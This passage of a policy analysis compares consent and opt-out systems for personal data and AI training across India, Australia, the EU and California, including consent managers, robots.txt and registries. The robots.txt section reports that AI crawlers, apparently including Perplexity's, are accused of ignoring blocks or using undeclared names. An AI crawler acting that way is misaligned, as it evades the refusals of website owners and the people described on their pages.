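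Sahamati now has official standing to deal with such questions, because the Reserve Bank recognised it as the network's self-regulatory organisation on 5 June 2026 (RBI, *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem*, 2026). But its funding could discourage it from setting strict limits. Under a fee model that took effect on 1 December 2026, companies that collect data pay the aggregators, which pass shares on to the banks and to Sahamati. If the fees rise with the number of fetches, as seems likely, Sahamati, which sets the limits, and the aggregators, which enforce them, both earn more when more data moves.

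### Health records in India and data intermediaries in Europe

India also has a consent system for health records, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, which the government launched nationally in September 2021. It gives patients a health account number and lets hospitals and apps exchange records under a consent artefact much like the financial one. The government had issued more than 700 million account numbers by early 2025. But press reports in 2021 described people automatically receiving one when they used their national identity number to register for a Covid vaccination, so the total is a poor guide to how many patients have ever approved or refused a request.

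Incentives are also weaker in health care than in finance. A lender that fetches a statement can make a profitable loan minutes later, while a hospital that shares a record mostly helps someone else. Since 2023 the government has paid hospitals and software companies to connect and link records, which suggests they had little reason to do it on their own.

The EU wrote rules for data intermediaries before there was much of a market for their services. Its Data Governance Act, in force since 2022 and applicable since September 2023, covers companies that arrange data sharing between people and organisations. They must notify a national authority, keep the service separate from their other business and not use the data for their own purposes. By late 2025, a few dozen companies at most had notified an authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the scheme voluntary.

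The Act doesn't require anyone to send or accept data through an intermediary, and it bars intermediaries from making money in the most obvious way. India's new consent managers, which are also neutral and optional, will start in a similar position. Account Aggregators had the same disadvantages, but lenders badly wanted the data they carried.

### Australia's Consumer Data Right

Australia instead requires banks to send a customer's data to an accredited company when the customer asks. This requirement, part of the Consumer Data Right, began with the largest banks in July 2020. Energy retailers have the same duty, and the largest non-bank lenders joined in November 2026, according to the Consumer Data Right website.

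Early uptake of Australia's Consumer Data Right was very low. Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024) found that 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The study was done for the Australian Banking Association, whose members had an interest in showing that the system was poor value. Banks had spent about 1.5 billion Australian dollars on it by then.

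Accenture also published a figure for how many arrangements end, which the Indian network does not. Of the 404,000 arrangements active at some point in 2023, 206,000 (51%) expired or were revoked by the end of the year. The average arrangement lasted five months. Accenture did not separate withdrawals from expiries, so the figure doesn't show how often people change their minds. It thought many customers didn't renew because they saw too little value in the services.

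In the Australian Treasury's *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* (2025), officials put much of the blame on the consent rules, writing that needlessly complex requirements had contributed to the large share of customers who started the process and didn't finish. They also pointed to banks with little reason to help, products that few customers found compelling, and high costs for smaller banks. The consent system also had to compete with screen scraping, in which software logs in with the customer's password. Companies could get the same data that way and follow only the weaker general privacy law.

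In August 2024 the Australian government announced a reset, and it has since simplified consent and cut compliance costs. Treasury counted 226,000 users in the first half of 2024, and FinTech Australia's *CDR reforms would add $1.2 billion annually to economy, new report* put the number at nearly 1.2 million in April 2026, about 4% of Australians. India's 40 to 50 million customers are about 3% of its population. The comparison is rough because the Indian figure counts anyone who has ever used the network and the Australian one counts current users, but it is hard to argue that India succeeded where Australia failed.

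Raw counts of data requests are an even worse guide. FinTech Australia, an industry body, reports 7 billion requests for Australia's 1.2 million users, as many as all the deliveries on the Indian network. The two systems presumably count different things.

Australia's deletion rule poses the hardest problem for AI. When a consent expires or the customer withdraws it, the company must destroy or de-identify the data, and anything wholly or partly derived from it, unless an exception applies. The rule therefore covers credit scores and risk warnings, which in India can be kept after a consent ends. Companies told Treasury that the rule made it unfeasible to combine the data with the rest of their business, because they might later have to find and delete every output derived from it. The rule would be even more daunting for a company that wanted to train a model on the data, and it wouldn't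 apply to a bank statement that the customer uploaded herself.

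## What the law requires of those who hold the data

Indian lenders can keep a borrower's credit score after her consent ends, while Australia's deletion rule would usually require them to delete it. India's 2023 data protection Act may reduce this difference when its main duties begin in May 2027. The Act defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual, which seems to cover both the borrower's bank statement and the score a lender calculates from it. A company must erase personal data when the person withdraws consent, unless a law requires it to keep the data. The lender would therefore probably have to erase the score too, once the compulsory one-year retention period ends.

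### What a data fiduciary must do

A company may process personal data only with consent or for one of the Act's listed "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and court orders. The purpose must also be lawful, but under the Act any purpose not expressly forbidden by law is lawful, even if it is unfair to the person.

Before asking for consent, the company must give the person a notice. Under MeitY's Rules, the notice must be understandable without reading anything else the company has published. It must describe the specific service or use that the processing makes possible, and link to a place where she can withdraw consent or complain. She can read it in English or any of 22 Indian languages. If she later disputes her consent, the company has to prove that it gave the notice and that she agreed.

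The rules are looser for consents given before the Act. A company must send those customers a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable, but it can keep using their data until they withdraw consent. A company therefore seems able to rely on a broad permission it got years ago, perhaps to "improve our services", until the customer objects. This gives companies a reason to collect as many permissions as they can before May 2027.

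The company must also protect the data with safeguards such as encryption or masking, control who can access it, and keep logs that would reveal unauthorised access. After a breach, it must tell the people affected and the Data Protection Board without delay, and send the Board a fuller account within 72 hours. If the company is likely to use the data to make a decision about someone, or to pass it to another data fiduciary, it must make sure the data is complete, accurate and consistent. A lender that scored the shopkeeper using a statement with a month missing could be in breach even though she had consented to everything.

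A company must erase personal data when the user withdraws consent, and also once it is reasonable to assume that the data is no longer serving its purpose. For the largest shopping, gaming and social media platforms, MeitY has set this point at three years without contact from the user. The platform must warn the user at least 48 hours before it deletes the data.

Most companies hand some of this work to contractors, which the Act calls data processors. The company needs a valid contract with each of its processors and remains responsible for what they do with the data. When a customer withdraws consent, the company must make its processors stop using the data and erase their copies, subject to the same retention rules. An AI developer that trained a model for a lender, following the lender's instructions, would normally be a processor. If it kept the statements to improve its own products,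 it would be deciding the purpose itself and would owe all the duties of a data fiduciary.

The Board will be able to fine companies for breaches that it considers significant.

| Breach | Maximum fine (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security measures | 2.5 billion |
| Failing to report a data breach | 2 billion |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | 2 billion |
| Breaking the extra duties of large companies | 1.5 billion |
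| Any other breach, such as using data beyond its stated purpose or ignoring a withdrawal | 500 million |

A company therefore risks a penalty five times as large for poor security as for training a model on data it had no consent to use. The Act's definition of a data breach includes some unauthorised processing, so the Board could conceivably treat secret training as a security failure. But the processing must compromise the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a company's deliberate use of its own files doesn't fit that requirement well.

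The fines go to the government, not to the people affected. The Act also removes an older provision that let people claim compensation from companies that were careless with sensitive data, and it bars civil courts from hearing matters that fall under the Board's authority. A customer must first complain to the company, which has up to 90 days to respond. The Board then has six months to complete an inquiry, which it can extend by three months at a time.

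A customer's best way to detect a breach is to use her right to ask a company for a summary of her data, what it has done with the data, and whom it has shared the data with. A truthful answer would have to mention any training on her data, but the company writes the answer and she can't check it.

### Extra duties for large companies

The government can designate a company or class of companies as a "Significant Data Fiduciary". It considers how much data they process, how sensitive the data is, and the risks to elections and state security. A designated company must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. Every twelve months it must assess the risks of its processing, undergo an audit and have the significant findings sent to the Board.

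It must also check that its technical systems, including "algorithmic software", are not likely to endanger the rights of data principals. This is the closest the Rules come to regulating AI models directly, but what it requires depends on which rights count. The Act lists rights to access, correction, erasure, complaint, and naming someone to act after one's death or incapacity, but no right to fair treatment by a model. If only the listed rights count, a company could comply while its model overcharged people, as long as it still answered their requests for information. India's Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 2017, which might support a wider reading.

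### What a consent manager must do

A consent manager's duties are stricter. It must act loyally for the data principal, keep records of her consents and be unable to read her data. MeitY adds rules to protect the consent manager's independence. Its directors and senior managers may not have shareholdings, jobs or other financial ties with data fiduciaries that create a conflict of interest. The consent manager must write the conflict rules into its articles of association and may amend them only with the Board's approval. It must also publish the name of everyone who owns more than 2% of its shares, and its owners need the Board's approval to sell control of it. These rules should make it hard for a lender to quietly buy the company that carries its requests.

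Applicants must be companies incorporated in India with a net worth (assets minus liabilities) of at least 20 million rupees, about 200,000 US dollars. They must also show adequate earning prospects and obtain independent certification that their platforms meet the Board's standards. The net worth requirement is low for a company that might hold the consent histories of millions of people. The maximum fine for breaching a consent manager's duties is 25 times the required net worth, so a small consent manager could not pay it. The Board's power to suspend or cancel its registration is therefore probably the more useful threat.

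A lender can therefore decide how to use the shopkeeper's data without owing her any loyalty, and the company that does owe her loyalty cannot control what the lender does.

### Information fiduciaries and the duty of loyalty

In 2018, an Indian government committee chaired by the former Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna proposed the term "data fiduciary", arguing that people have to trust the organisations that hold their data. The committee's draft bill also required those organisations to process data in a fair and reasonable way, and the 2019 bill kept a similar duty. Parliament kept the term in the 2023 Act but dropped the duty.

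In the United States, the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin had already argued for a duty like this, most fully in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). The law requires doctors and lawyers to be careful, discreet and loyal because their clients must reveal sensitive facts to them and can't easily judge their work. Balkin argued that online companies are in a similar position, because they know a great deal about users who can't see what happens to their data. He wanted lighter duties for these companies than for doctors. The companies could still sell advertising, but they could not win people's trust and then use their data against them.

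Balkin also had a constitutional reason. American courts sometimes treat the use and sale of data as protected speech, which puts privacy laws at risk of being struck down. But nobody thinks a lawyer has a free speech right to sell a client's secrets. If online companies were fiduciaries too, he argued, Congress could restrict what they do with personal data on the same basis.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) proposes forbidding companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The limit would apply even to people who had clicked "agree." Senator Brian Schatz's narrower Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, would have barred online services from using data to benefit themselves at a user's expense where this would cause foreseeable and material financial or physical harm.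 Congress did not pass it.

The best-known objection comes from Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as most large American technology companies were, must put shareholders first, so they could not also be loyal to users when the two interests clashed. Khan and Pozen expected constant clashes, because a social media company profits when users spend more time and reveal more than is good for them, whereas a doctor doesn't normally profit from a patient getting sicker. A strong duty would require these companies to give up their business model, and a weak one would stop only the worst abuses. They also feared that a weak duty would reduce the pressure on lawmakers to break up dominant companies or restrict targeted advertising.

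Balkin's answer to the shareholder argument, in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), is that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A chemical company's directors can't dump waste in a river to please shareholders, and a duty to users would limit the directors of a company that holds personal data in the same way. This seems right to me, and it is even stronger in India, where the Companies Act already requires directors to consider employees and the community as well as shareholders.

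Courts might still weaken a general fiduciary duty until companies could live with it. Richards and Hartzog propose pairing the duty with specific bans, for example on manipulative design, so that less depends on how a judge understands "best interests". But the bans may then provide most of the protection, and lawmakers could pass them without calling anyone a fiduciary.

### A harmful use with valid consent

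Suppose the shopkeeper uses a budgeting app, and the company behind it asks for her bank transactions through her consent manager. The company tells her honestly in the notice that it will predict when she will be short of cash, offer her short-term loans on those days, and set each price by how likely she is to accept it. She reads the notice and agrees. The company then learns that she takes almost any offer when her balance falls below 2,000 rupees, so it charges her more at those times.

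The company seems to have met its duties under the Act. It named the purpose, used only the data it needed and kept the data secure. The accuracy duty makes things worse for her, because better data lets the company set its prices more precisely. If she withdraws her consent, the company must stop making predictions about her, but she still owes the money.

If lending or consumer law expressly forbade this kind of pricing, the purpose would be unlawful and her consent to it would be invalid. The Act itself bars a company from processing a child's data in a way that is likely to harm the child's well-being, even if a parent consents, but Parliament wrote no similar rule for adults.

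Under a duty of loyalty, the result would probably be different. The pricing benefits the company at her expense and causes financial harm that the company could easily foresee, so it would fail both Schatz's test and the stricter one proposed by Richards and Hartzog. Khan and Pozen would be right that a company that relied entirely on such loans could not stay in business under the duty, but in this case that looks like a good outcome.

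The consent manager already owes her loyalty, but what this requires is unclear. It can read the notice, so it could warn her that the company sets prices based on how likely she is to accept, though the Rules don't settle whether it has to. Refusing to carry the request would be riskier, because MeitY requires a consent manager to let its users consent to requests from companies on its platform.

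A duty of loyalty would do less to protect people when a company uses their data to train a model than when it uses the data against them. Suppose the company asks to use her old transactions only to train the pricing model. One statement among millions barely changes the model, so her own data does her almost no harm. Other borrowers will pay the higher prices, including people who never gave the company any data, and a duty owed to her would not protect them.

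### Two rulebooks and an unsettled fee

According to LiveLaw, Account Aggregators and consent managers control access to the same data through separate systems, with different qualifications for each. An aggregator doesn't seem to break the Act by not registering as a consent manager, because the Act defines a consent manager as a person registered with the Board. An unregistered aggregator would still be a data fiduciary for the phone numbers and consent logs it holds, but it would not owe the duty of loyalty that MeitY imposes on consent managers.

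The Act adds to other laws and prevails if there is a conflict. Most of the Reserve Bank's rules are stricter than the Act, so a lender can obey both. For example, the Act largely exempts lenders from its consent rules when they look into the finances of a borrower who has defaulted, but a lender still needs a consent artefact to get that borrower's records through an aggregator. A lender that misused the records could face both the Reserve Bank's ombudsman and the Board over the same conduct, and neither the Act nor the Rules sets out how the two divide the work.

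MeitY's Rules also don't cover who pays for consent managers. Few people would pay to manage their consents, so the money will probably come from the companies that want the data, as it does with Account Aggregators. Relying on that income could make it harder for a consent manager to meet its duty to avoid conflicts of interest. The detailed conflict rules cover shareholdings, jobs and managers' financial ties, but not the consent manager's ordinary income.

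How the fee is structured could matter more than who pays it. A consent manager paid for each approved request would lose income whenever it warned users or made refusing easier, and it would earn nothing from a withdrawal. A flat annual fee from each company would weaken this incentive, though the consent manager would still need to keep those companies as customers. The Board has no members, but if it did, it could set rules on fees through its directions or as a condition of certification.

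### Registration, the Board and the courts

The law is taking effect in stages.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, and the rules for setting up the Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to investigate breaches of their registration conditions |
| 13 May 2027 | Notice, consent, security, erasure, the extra duties of large companies, most fines, and people's right to act through a consent manager |

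The Act's main duties don't take effect until May 2027. Until then, a company that trains a model on its customers' records is subject only to less extensive rules from 2011.

As Rijo reported, MeitY's most senior official, S. Krishnan, launched the registration portal on 14 November 2026. Applications go to the Board, which must check each applicant before registering it. But Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) quoted an official confirming that the government had not finalised the appointments of its chairperson and members by that day. The ministry had advertised the posts on 6 May. No appointment had been reported by early December.

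Under the Act, a vacancy on the Board does not invalidate its decisions, but a meeting needs a third of the members, so a Board with no members can't hold one. Applications presumably have to wait. If the government appoints the members in the spring, they will have a few weeks to check the first consent managers before people are supposed to be able to use them. The vacancies already affect litigants too. *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes a growing body of cases in which courts refer them to the Board.

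The Board's independence will be in question even when it is complete. The Act calls it an independent body, but the government appoints its members to two-year terms and may reappoint them. Senior civil servants chair the committees that choose candidates, and the government picks the committees' outside experts. Members hearing a complaint against a ministry would know that the government decides whether they are reappointed.

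This appointment procedure is one of several provisions that campaigners have asked the Supreme Court to strike down. Venkatesh Nayak, who campaigns for access to official records, brought the lead case. The other petitioners include the journalists' group The Reporters' Collective, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). Their main target is an amendment that lets officials refuse requests under India's Right to Information Act for any information relating to a person. The old exemption was narrower and allowed disclosure in the public interest. DSCI's *Case Brief on Venkatesh Nayak*, from an Indian data security body, summarises the argument that the constitutional rights to free speech and to life include a right to know what the state does.

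The other provisions under challenge include the exemptions for state agencies and the rule that only significant breaches lead to fines, according to the law firm Fox Mandal. In February 2026 the Court declined to suspend the law and said a larger bench should consider the case.

Media companies, some of them linked to the Ambani and Adani business groups, brought their own challenge in October. The Act has no exemption for journalism, which their counsel called pre-censorship (Roy and Chatterjee, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, 2026). The Court asked the government to respond to their request for a stay of the provisions they object to (Hindustan Times, *Data protection law challenge*, 2026). It was due to hear the case with the earlier ones on 17 November (Deccan Chronicle, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*,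 2026). No stay had been reported by early December.

Nayak's case does not challenge the rules on consent or consent managers. A ruling against the appointment procedure would still affect them, because the government would have to choose the Board in some other way, and only the Board can register a consent manager.

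## Which training data a consent system can reach

Even with a working Board and registered consent managers, developers could do much AI training without sending any requests through those managers. A developer can send a request only if it knows whose data it has and can contact that person, and it has a reason to do so only if the law requires that person's consent. Whether these conditions are met depends mostly on where the data came from.

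A company training a general-purpose chatbot could get the shopkeeper's data in four ways. She may have given the company records while using one of its other services, or talked to an earlier version of the chatbot. The company may have bought or licensed a dataset that includes information about her. Or its crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, may have collected a page that mentions her.

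| Source | Does the developer know whose data it is? | Can it contact her? | Does India require her consent? | Does the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records given to a service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not, but she can object |
| Chatbot conversations | Usually, from her account | Usually | Yes | Usually not, but she can object |
| Licensed or purchased datasets | Often only the seller knows | Often only through the seller | Yes, if she is identifiable | Usually not |
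| Public web pages | Rarely | Rarely | Not if she published the data herself | Usually not, but she can object |

The Indian column describes the law from May 2027 and leaves out an exemption for research that could change several of the answers.

### Records and conversations

The company has an email address or phone number for each account holder, so it could easily ask them for permission through a consent manager. Under the Indian Act, it would have to ask separately for permission to train on their data, as a lender would.

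Under one of the Act's "legitimate uses", if a person volunteers data for a particular purpose, a company may use it for that purpose until she objects. In the Act's example, a pharmacy customer gives her details and asks for a receipt by text message, and the pharmacy may use the details only to send the receipt. A chatbot user similarly volunteers a question to get an answer, so the company could probably use the question only to answer it, not to train a model.

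Developers have mostly trained on conversations unless users opted out. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on conversations by default. In the same year, Anthropic asked users of its consumer products to choose whether to allow training, but it had set the switch to allow it. Under the Indian Act, such a switch would probably be no more valid as consent than a pre-ticked box. A consent manager could help by asking about training separately from the terms of service, which people accept to keep chatting.

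When people use a chatbot without an account, the company has little more than an IP address and can't match the conversation to anyone's consent record. Users also write about relatives, customers and colleagues, whose consent the company doesn't have.

### Datasets that a developer buys

A hospital or online forum that licenses data to a developer may know whose data it is. The developer often doesn't, because the hospital or forum has pseudonymised the data, which means it has replaced names with codes and kept the list that links the two. This protects people's privacy, but it also means the developer can't contact them to ask for consent.

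The seller therefore has to obtain the consent. In India, a buyer that trains its own model is itself a data fiduciary and needs a consent that covers its use of the data as well as the sale. The seller could attach the identifier of a consent artefact to each record, so that the buyer could find and drop the record if the person withdrew consent before training began. The Act does not require sellers to do this.

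It's also unclear whether a coded record is still personal data once a buyer holds it without the list of names. The Indian Act covers data about anyone who is identifiable "by or in relation to" the data, but it doesn't settle who must be able to identify them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that EU governments have proposed not treating pseudonymised data as personal data in the hands of a third party that can't identify the people behind it. The law would apply again if that party passed the data to someone who could. Under this proposal, the shopkeeper would have no right to object to training by a buyer that couldn't identify her.

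### The public web

The developer of a large language model may copy billions of pages. Some contain a name, but a name isn't enough to contact someone or tell them apart from others who share it. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) call such people secondary stakeholders because they influence an AI system without having a direct contract with it. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers and argued that people have to be informed before they can consent. Developers have little opportunity to inform anyone at this scale, so they usually rely on a website's terms of service instead, which Ajmani and colleagues consider far too broad to produce real consent.

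India's Act avoids much of this problem because it does not cover data that people made public themselves or that Indian law required someone else to publish. If the shopkeeper writes on her shop's public page that she is recovering from surgery, a developer can train on the post without her consent.

But the same fact falls under the Act if a neighbour posts it without asking her, or if a newspaper reports it, since the law has no exemption for journalism. The developer would need consent from a person it can't find. A crawler can't reliably tell these pages apart, because the legal difference depends on who made the information public. Read literally, the Act would make it very hard to train lawfully on ordinary Indian web pages about people other than the author. Companies will probably look for another way to comply.

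The research exemption is the most obvious one for an AI developer to claim. The Act does not apply to processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics if nobody uses the data to make a decision specific to a data principal and the processing meets standards set by MeitY. Those standards include using only necessary data and keeping it secure. The Act doesn't define research or limit the exemption to universities. A developer could argue that training is statistical work and involves no decision about the people in the training set.

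That argument is weaker for the software company's loan model. The company would use the shopkeeper's statement to build a system that makes decisions about other borrowers, and the exemption is unclear on whether the decision has to concern the person whose data was used. If the Board read the exemption broadly, companies could train on bank records without consent, and consent managers would have almost no part in AI training.

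The government can also exempt classes of companies, including startups, from the duties to give notice and to erase data. Until five years after the Act commences, it has a broader power to exempt any company or class of companies from any provision of the Act for a set period. The government could use this power to free AI developers from the consent requirement without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

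### Legitimate interests in Europe

European law covers more of the web but requires consent less often. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for information people have made public. However, consent is only one of its six legal grounds for processing, and developers usually rely on another, legitimate interests.

A company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground for processing personal data has to carry out an assessment, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission defines in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The company identifies an interest of its own or of a third party, considers whether the processing is necessary for that interest, and weighs the interest against the interests and rights of the people affected, particularly children. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators,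 accepted in December 2024 that AI developers could use this ground in some cases.

A person can object afterwards under Article 21 of the GDPR by giving reasons relating to her own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. Meta took this route in May 2025 when it began training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, notifying users and offering them a form to object. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. The form works best for account holders, because Meta can easily find their posts.

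The EU is now deciding whether to write this ground into the GDPR expressly for AI. The European Commission proposed doing so in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Member states opposed the AI article in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), but on 21 October they accepted a version of it as part of their joint position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

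Under that text, companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, but those interests must still be weighed against the interests of the people the data is about. The rules for sensitive data, such as health records, are stricter. Cornelißen explains that such data may be in a training set only incidentally, and a company that finds it must delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

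The Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object, according to a Council of the EU summary. The member states' text instead refers to Article 21, which lets a company refuse an objection, but the text applies the Article 21 right to all AI processing, whatever the legal ground.

The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that under the agreed text companies' interests would prevail automatically, and that the permission would extend to people who were never customers and to data from decades ago. The second point is right, though developers already use such data on the same ground. The first seems overstated, since the text keeps the balancing test. But regulators may find it harder to rule against a developer once the GDPR itself names AI training as a use this ground can support.

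None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, although noyb counts Germany as a supporter of the AI article. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament must then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

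*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists among the proposal's weaknesses that it leaves room for member states to reintroduce a consent requirement. A consent manager might then have permissions to handle in one member state but not in another.

Elsewhere in the EU, an intermediary would be more useful for passing on objections than permissions. The Commission proposed a similar system for online tracking, in which people would set a preference once, for example in their browser, and websites would have to respect it. Rudl reports that member states rejected the idea, with Germany and France among those warning that it could hurt European business.

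### Refusals attached to websites

An opt-out registry records refusals, and developers treat anyone not on it as willing. It works only if developers can match each entry to the data they hold. Existing registries handle this matching in different ways.

The most common opt-out is a small text file called robots.txt, which website owners have used since the 1990s to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. A crawler sends its name when it requests a page, and the file lists which parts of the site each named crawler may visit. Each entry therefore covers data based on the crawler's name and the page's address. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot for the crawler that collects training data, and other names for search and for fetching pages that a user asks about. A site can therefore refuse training but still appear in search results.

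A website's owner, not the people described on it, decides which crawlers to block. The shopkeeper could block GPTBot from her own site, but not from the review site where customers discuss her shop or from a page that copied her text. Changing robots.txt also doesn't affect pages that a crawler has already collected.

Website owners adopted these blocks quickly. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in widely used training collections, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a review of research, reports that growth in restrictions later slowed and that a small but growing number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers.

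Crawlers do not always obey robots.txt. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a review by Sony AI researchers, cites evidence that crawlers obey less often as the instructions become more restrictive, and that many rarely check the file. Some malicious crawlers pose as others that have wider access. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, published evidence that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its crawler. Perplexity disputed this. TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to websites, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits if publishers worry about this, and its customers are not a random sample of the web.

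The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group developing a clearer signal. Its drafts would let a site state, for example, that nobody may use a page to train AI. One part of the work defines the vocabulary, and the other specifies how to attach a preference to a page or to robots.txt.

Neither part of the standard is finished. The latest vocabulary draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), states that its contents don't reflect a consensus of the group. An earlier attempt to agree on a final text failed, and IETF meeting notes describe a plan to cut the contentious terms. IETF's *AI Preferences* listed the draft on attaching preferences as expired, and Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026) found no deployments by 22 August. The group has decided not to create any means of enforcement, so even a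 finished standard would depend on crawlers' cooperation. Meanwhile, Cloudflare has announced that it will add its own line, with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training, to the robots.txt files it manages for customers.

### Lists of works and lists of people

EU copyright law gives some refusals legal force. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, which includes much AI training, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations for online material should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

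A reservation can be placed in robots.txt, in a page's code or in the file itself, and it applies to the site, page or file that carries it. Its form can affect whether it counts. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had relied on a sentence in a picture agency's terms of use. The court was not persuaded that software in 2021 could have read the sentence as a reservation.

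The right also belongs to the copyright holder. If a photographer takes the shopkeeper's portrait, only the photographer can reserve the rights to it. She would have to rely on the GDPR to control how her face is used, and the photographer might have licensed the picture for training.

In 2022 a company called Spawning launched Have I Been Trained, a site where artists and others could search LAION-5B, a dataset behind several image generators, and mark images they wanted developers to leave out. LAION-5B lists about 5.85 billion web addresses of images with captions, but not the images themselves, so Spawning could match an opt-out to the dataset by address. The opt-out missed copies of the same image at other addresses unless someone found and marked those too.

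Although the law didn't require developers to check the list, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed to honour it for its next model. By March 2023 Spawning had counted 80 million refusals, equal to about 1.4% of LAION-5B. Most came through platforms that registered their users' work in bulk, which suggests that such lists grow mainly when an organisation acts for many people.

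California has the strongest registry of people. Its Delete Act of 2023 created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, which lets a resident use one request to tell every registered data broker to delete her data. Data brokers are companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The platform opened to the public in January 2026, and since 1 August the state's more than 500 brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. Brokers face a fine of $200 a day for each request they ignore.

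The platform uses hashes to match a request to a broker's files without giving the broker new information about the person. A hash is a string of characters that a formula produces from a piece of text, such as an email address. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can simply run the formula backwards to recover the text. The platform publishes hashes of residents' details to the brokers, and each broker runs its own records through the same formula and looks for identical strings.

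Suppose the shopkeeper lived in California and registered the email address she uses now. A broker that had only an old one for her would produce a different hash and miss her, unless another detail such as her phone number matched. Matching hashes suits brokers because they organise their files around contact details, but it would be of little use on a web page that describes her by first name and street.

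The platform affects AI training indirectly. If a broker deletes the shopkeeper's record, it can't sell that record to a developer afterwards. A developer that bought the data earlier and isn't itself a broker seems to be outside the platform's reach. California now requires brokers to disclose, when they register, whether they sold or shared data with a developer of generative AI in the past year. The shopkeeper could at least use those disclosures to see which brokers matter for AI training.

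Like a consent manager, California's platform gives people one place to act across many companies. The main difference is that a company on a consent manager's platform has to ask for consent first, whereas a broker may trade in a Californian's data until she learns about the platform and uses it to stop the trade. But brokers have to use California's platform, while Indian companies don't have to use consent managers.

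### Checking permission when a model generates something

All these registries try to control what goes into a model. Hutiri and colleagues propose checking permission later, when someone asks a trained model for an output. They argue that consent to training is too blunt, because an artist who agrees has no direct control over how people use the model or for how long.

In their design, published in April 2026, one AI agent picks out any work or person named in the user's request, and a second looks these up in a consent registry, which holds each rights holder's conditions. The model generates the output only if the request meets those conditions, and the system records the event so that the rights holder can get credit and payment. Anything missing from the registry is off limits. Rights holders can change or revoke a consent, or set an end date for it.

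In the paper's example, a user asks for a version of the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. The registry has no entry for the song. Its entry for Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own original material but does not give permission to combine it with someone else's song. The system refuses and suggests a request that would meet her conditions.

Withdrawal works well here, at least for new outputs. Each generation is a separate event, so a system can refuse the next request, much as an Account Aggregator refuses the next fetch. Withdrawal doesn't remove anything the model has already learned.

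Hutiri and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Rights holders in the same song may disagree, and nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre. It isn't clear who should own the registry or how well the checks would resist users trying to trick them. Famous artists would gain most, because people ask for them by name. Some artists oppose generative AI whatever the terms.

This last weakness in matching is worse for ordinary personal data. A user has to name Grimes, or describe her recognisably, to get her voice. Nobody needs to name the shopkeeper to benefit from a loan model trained on her statement, so a check on requests would never find her. The design protects people whose identity the user wants. It also relies on developers to run the check, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can skip it.

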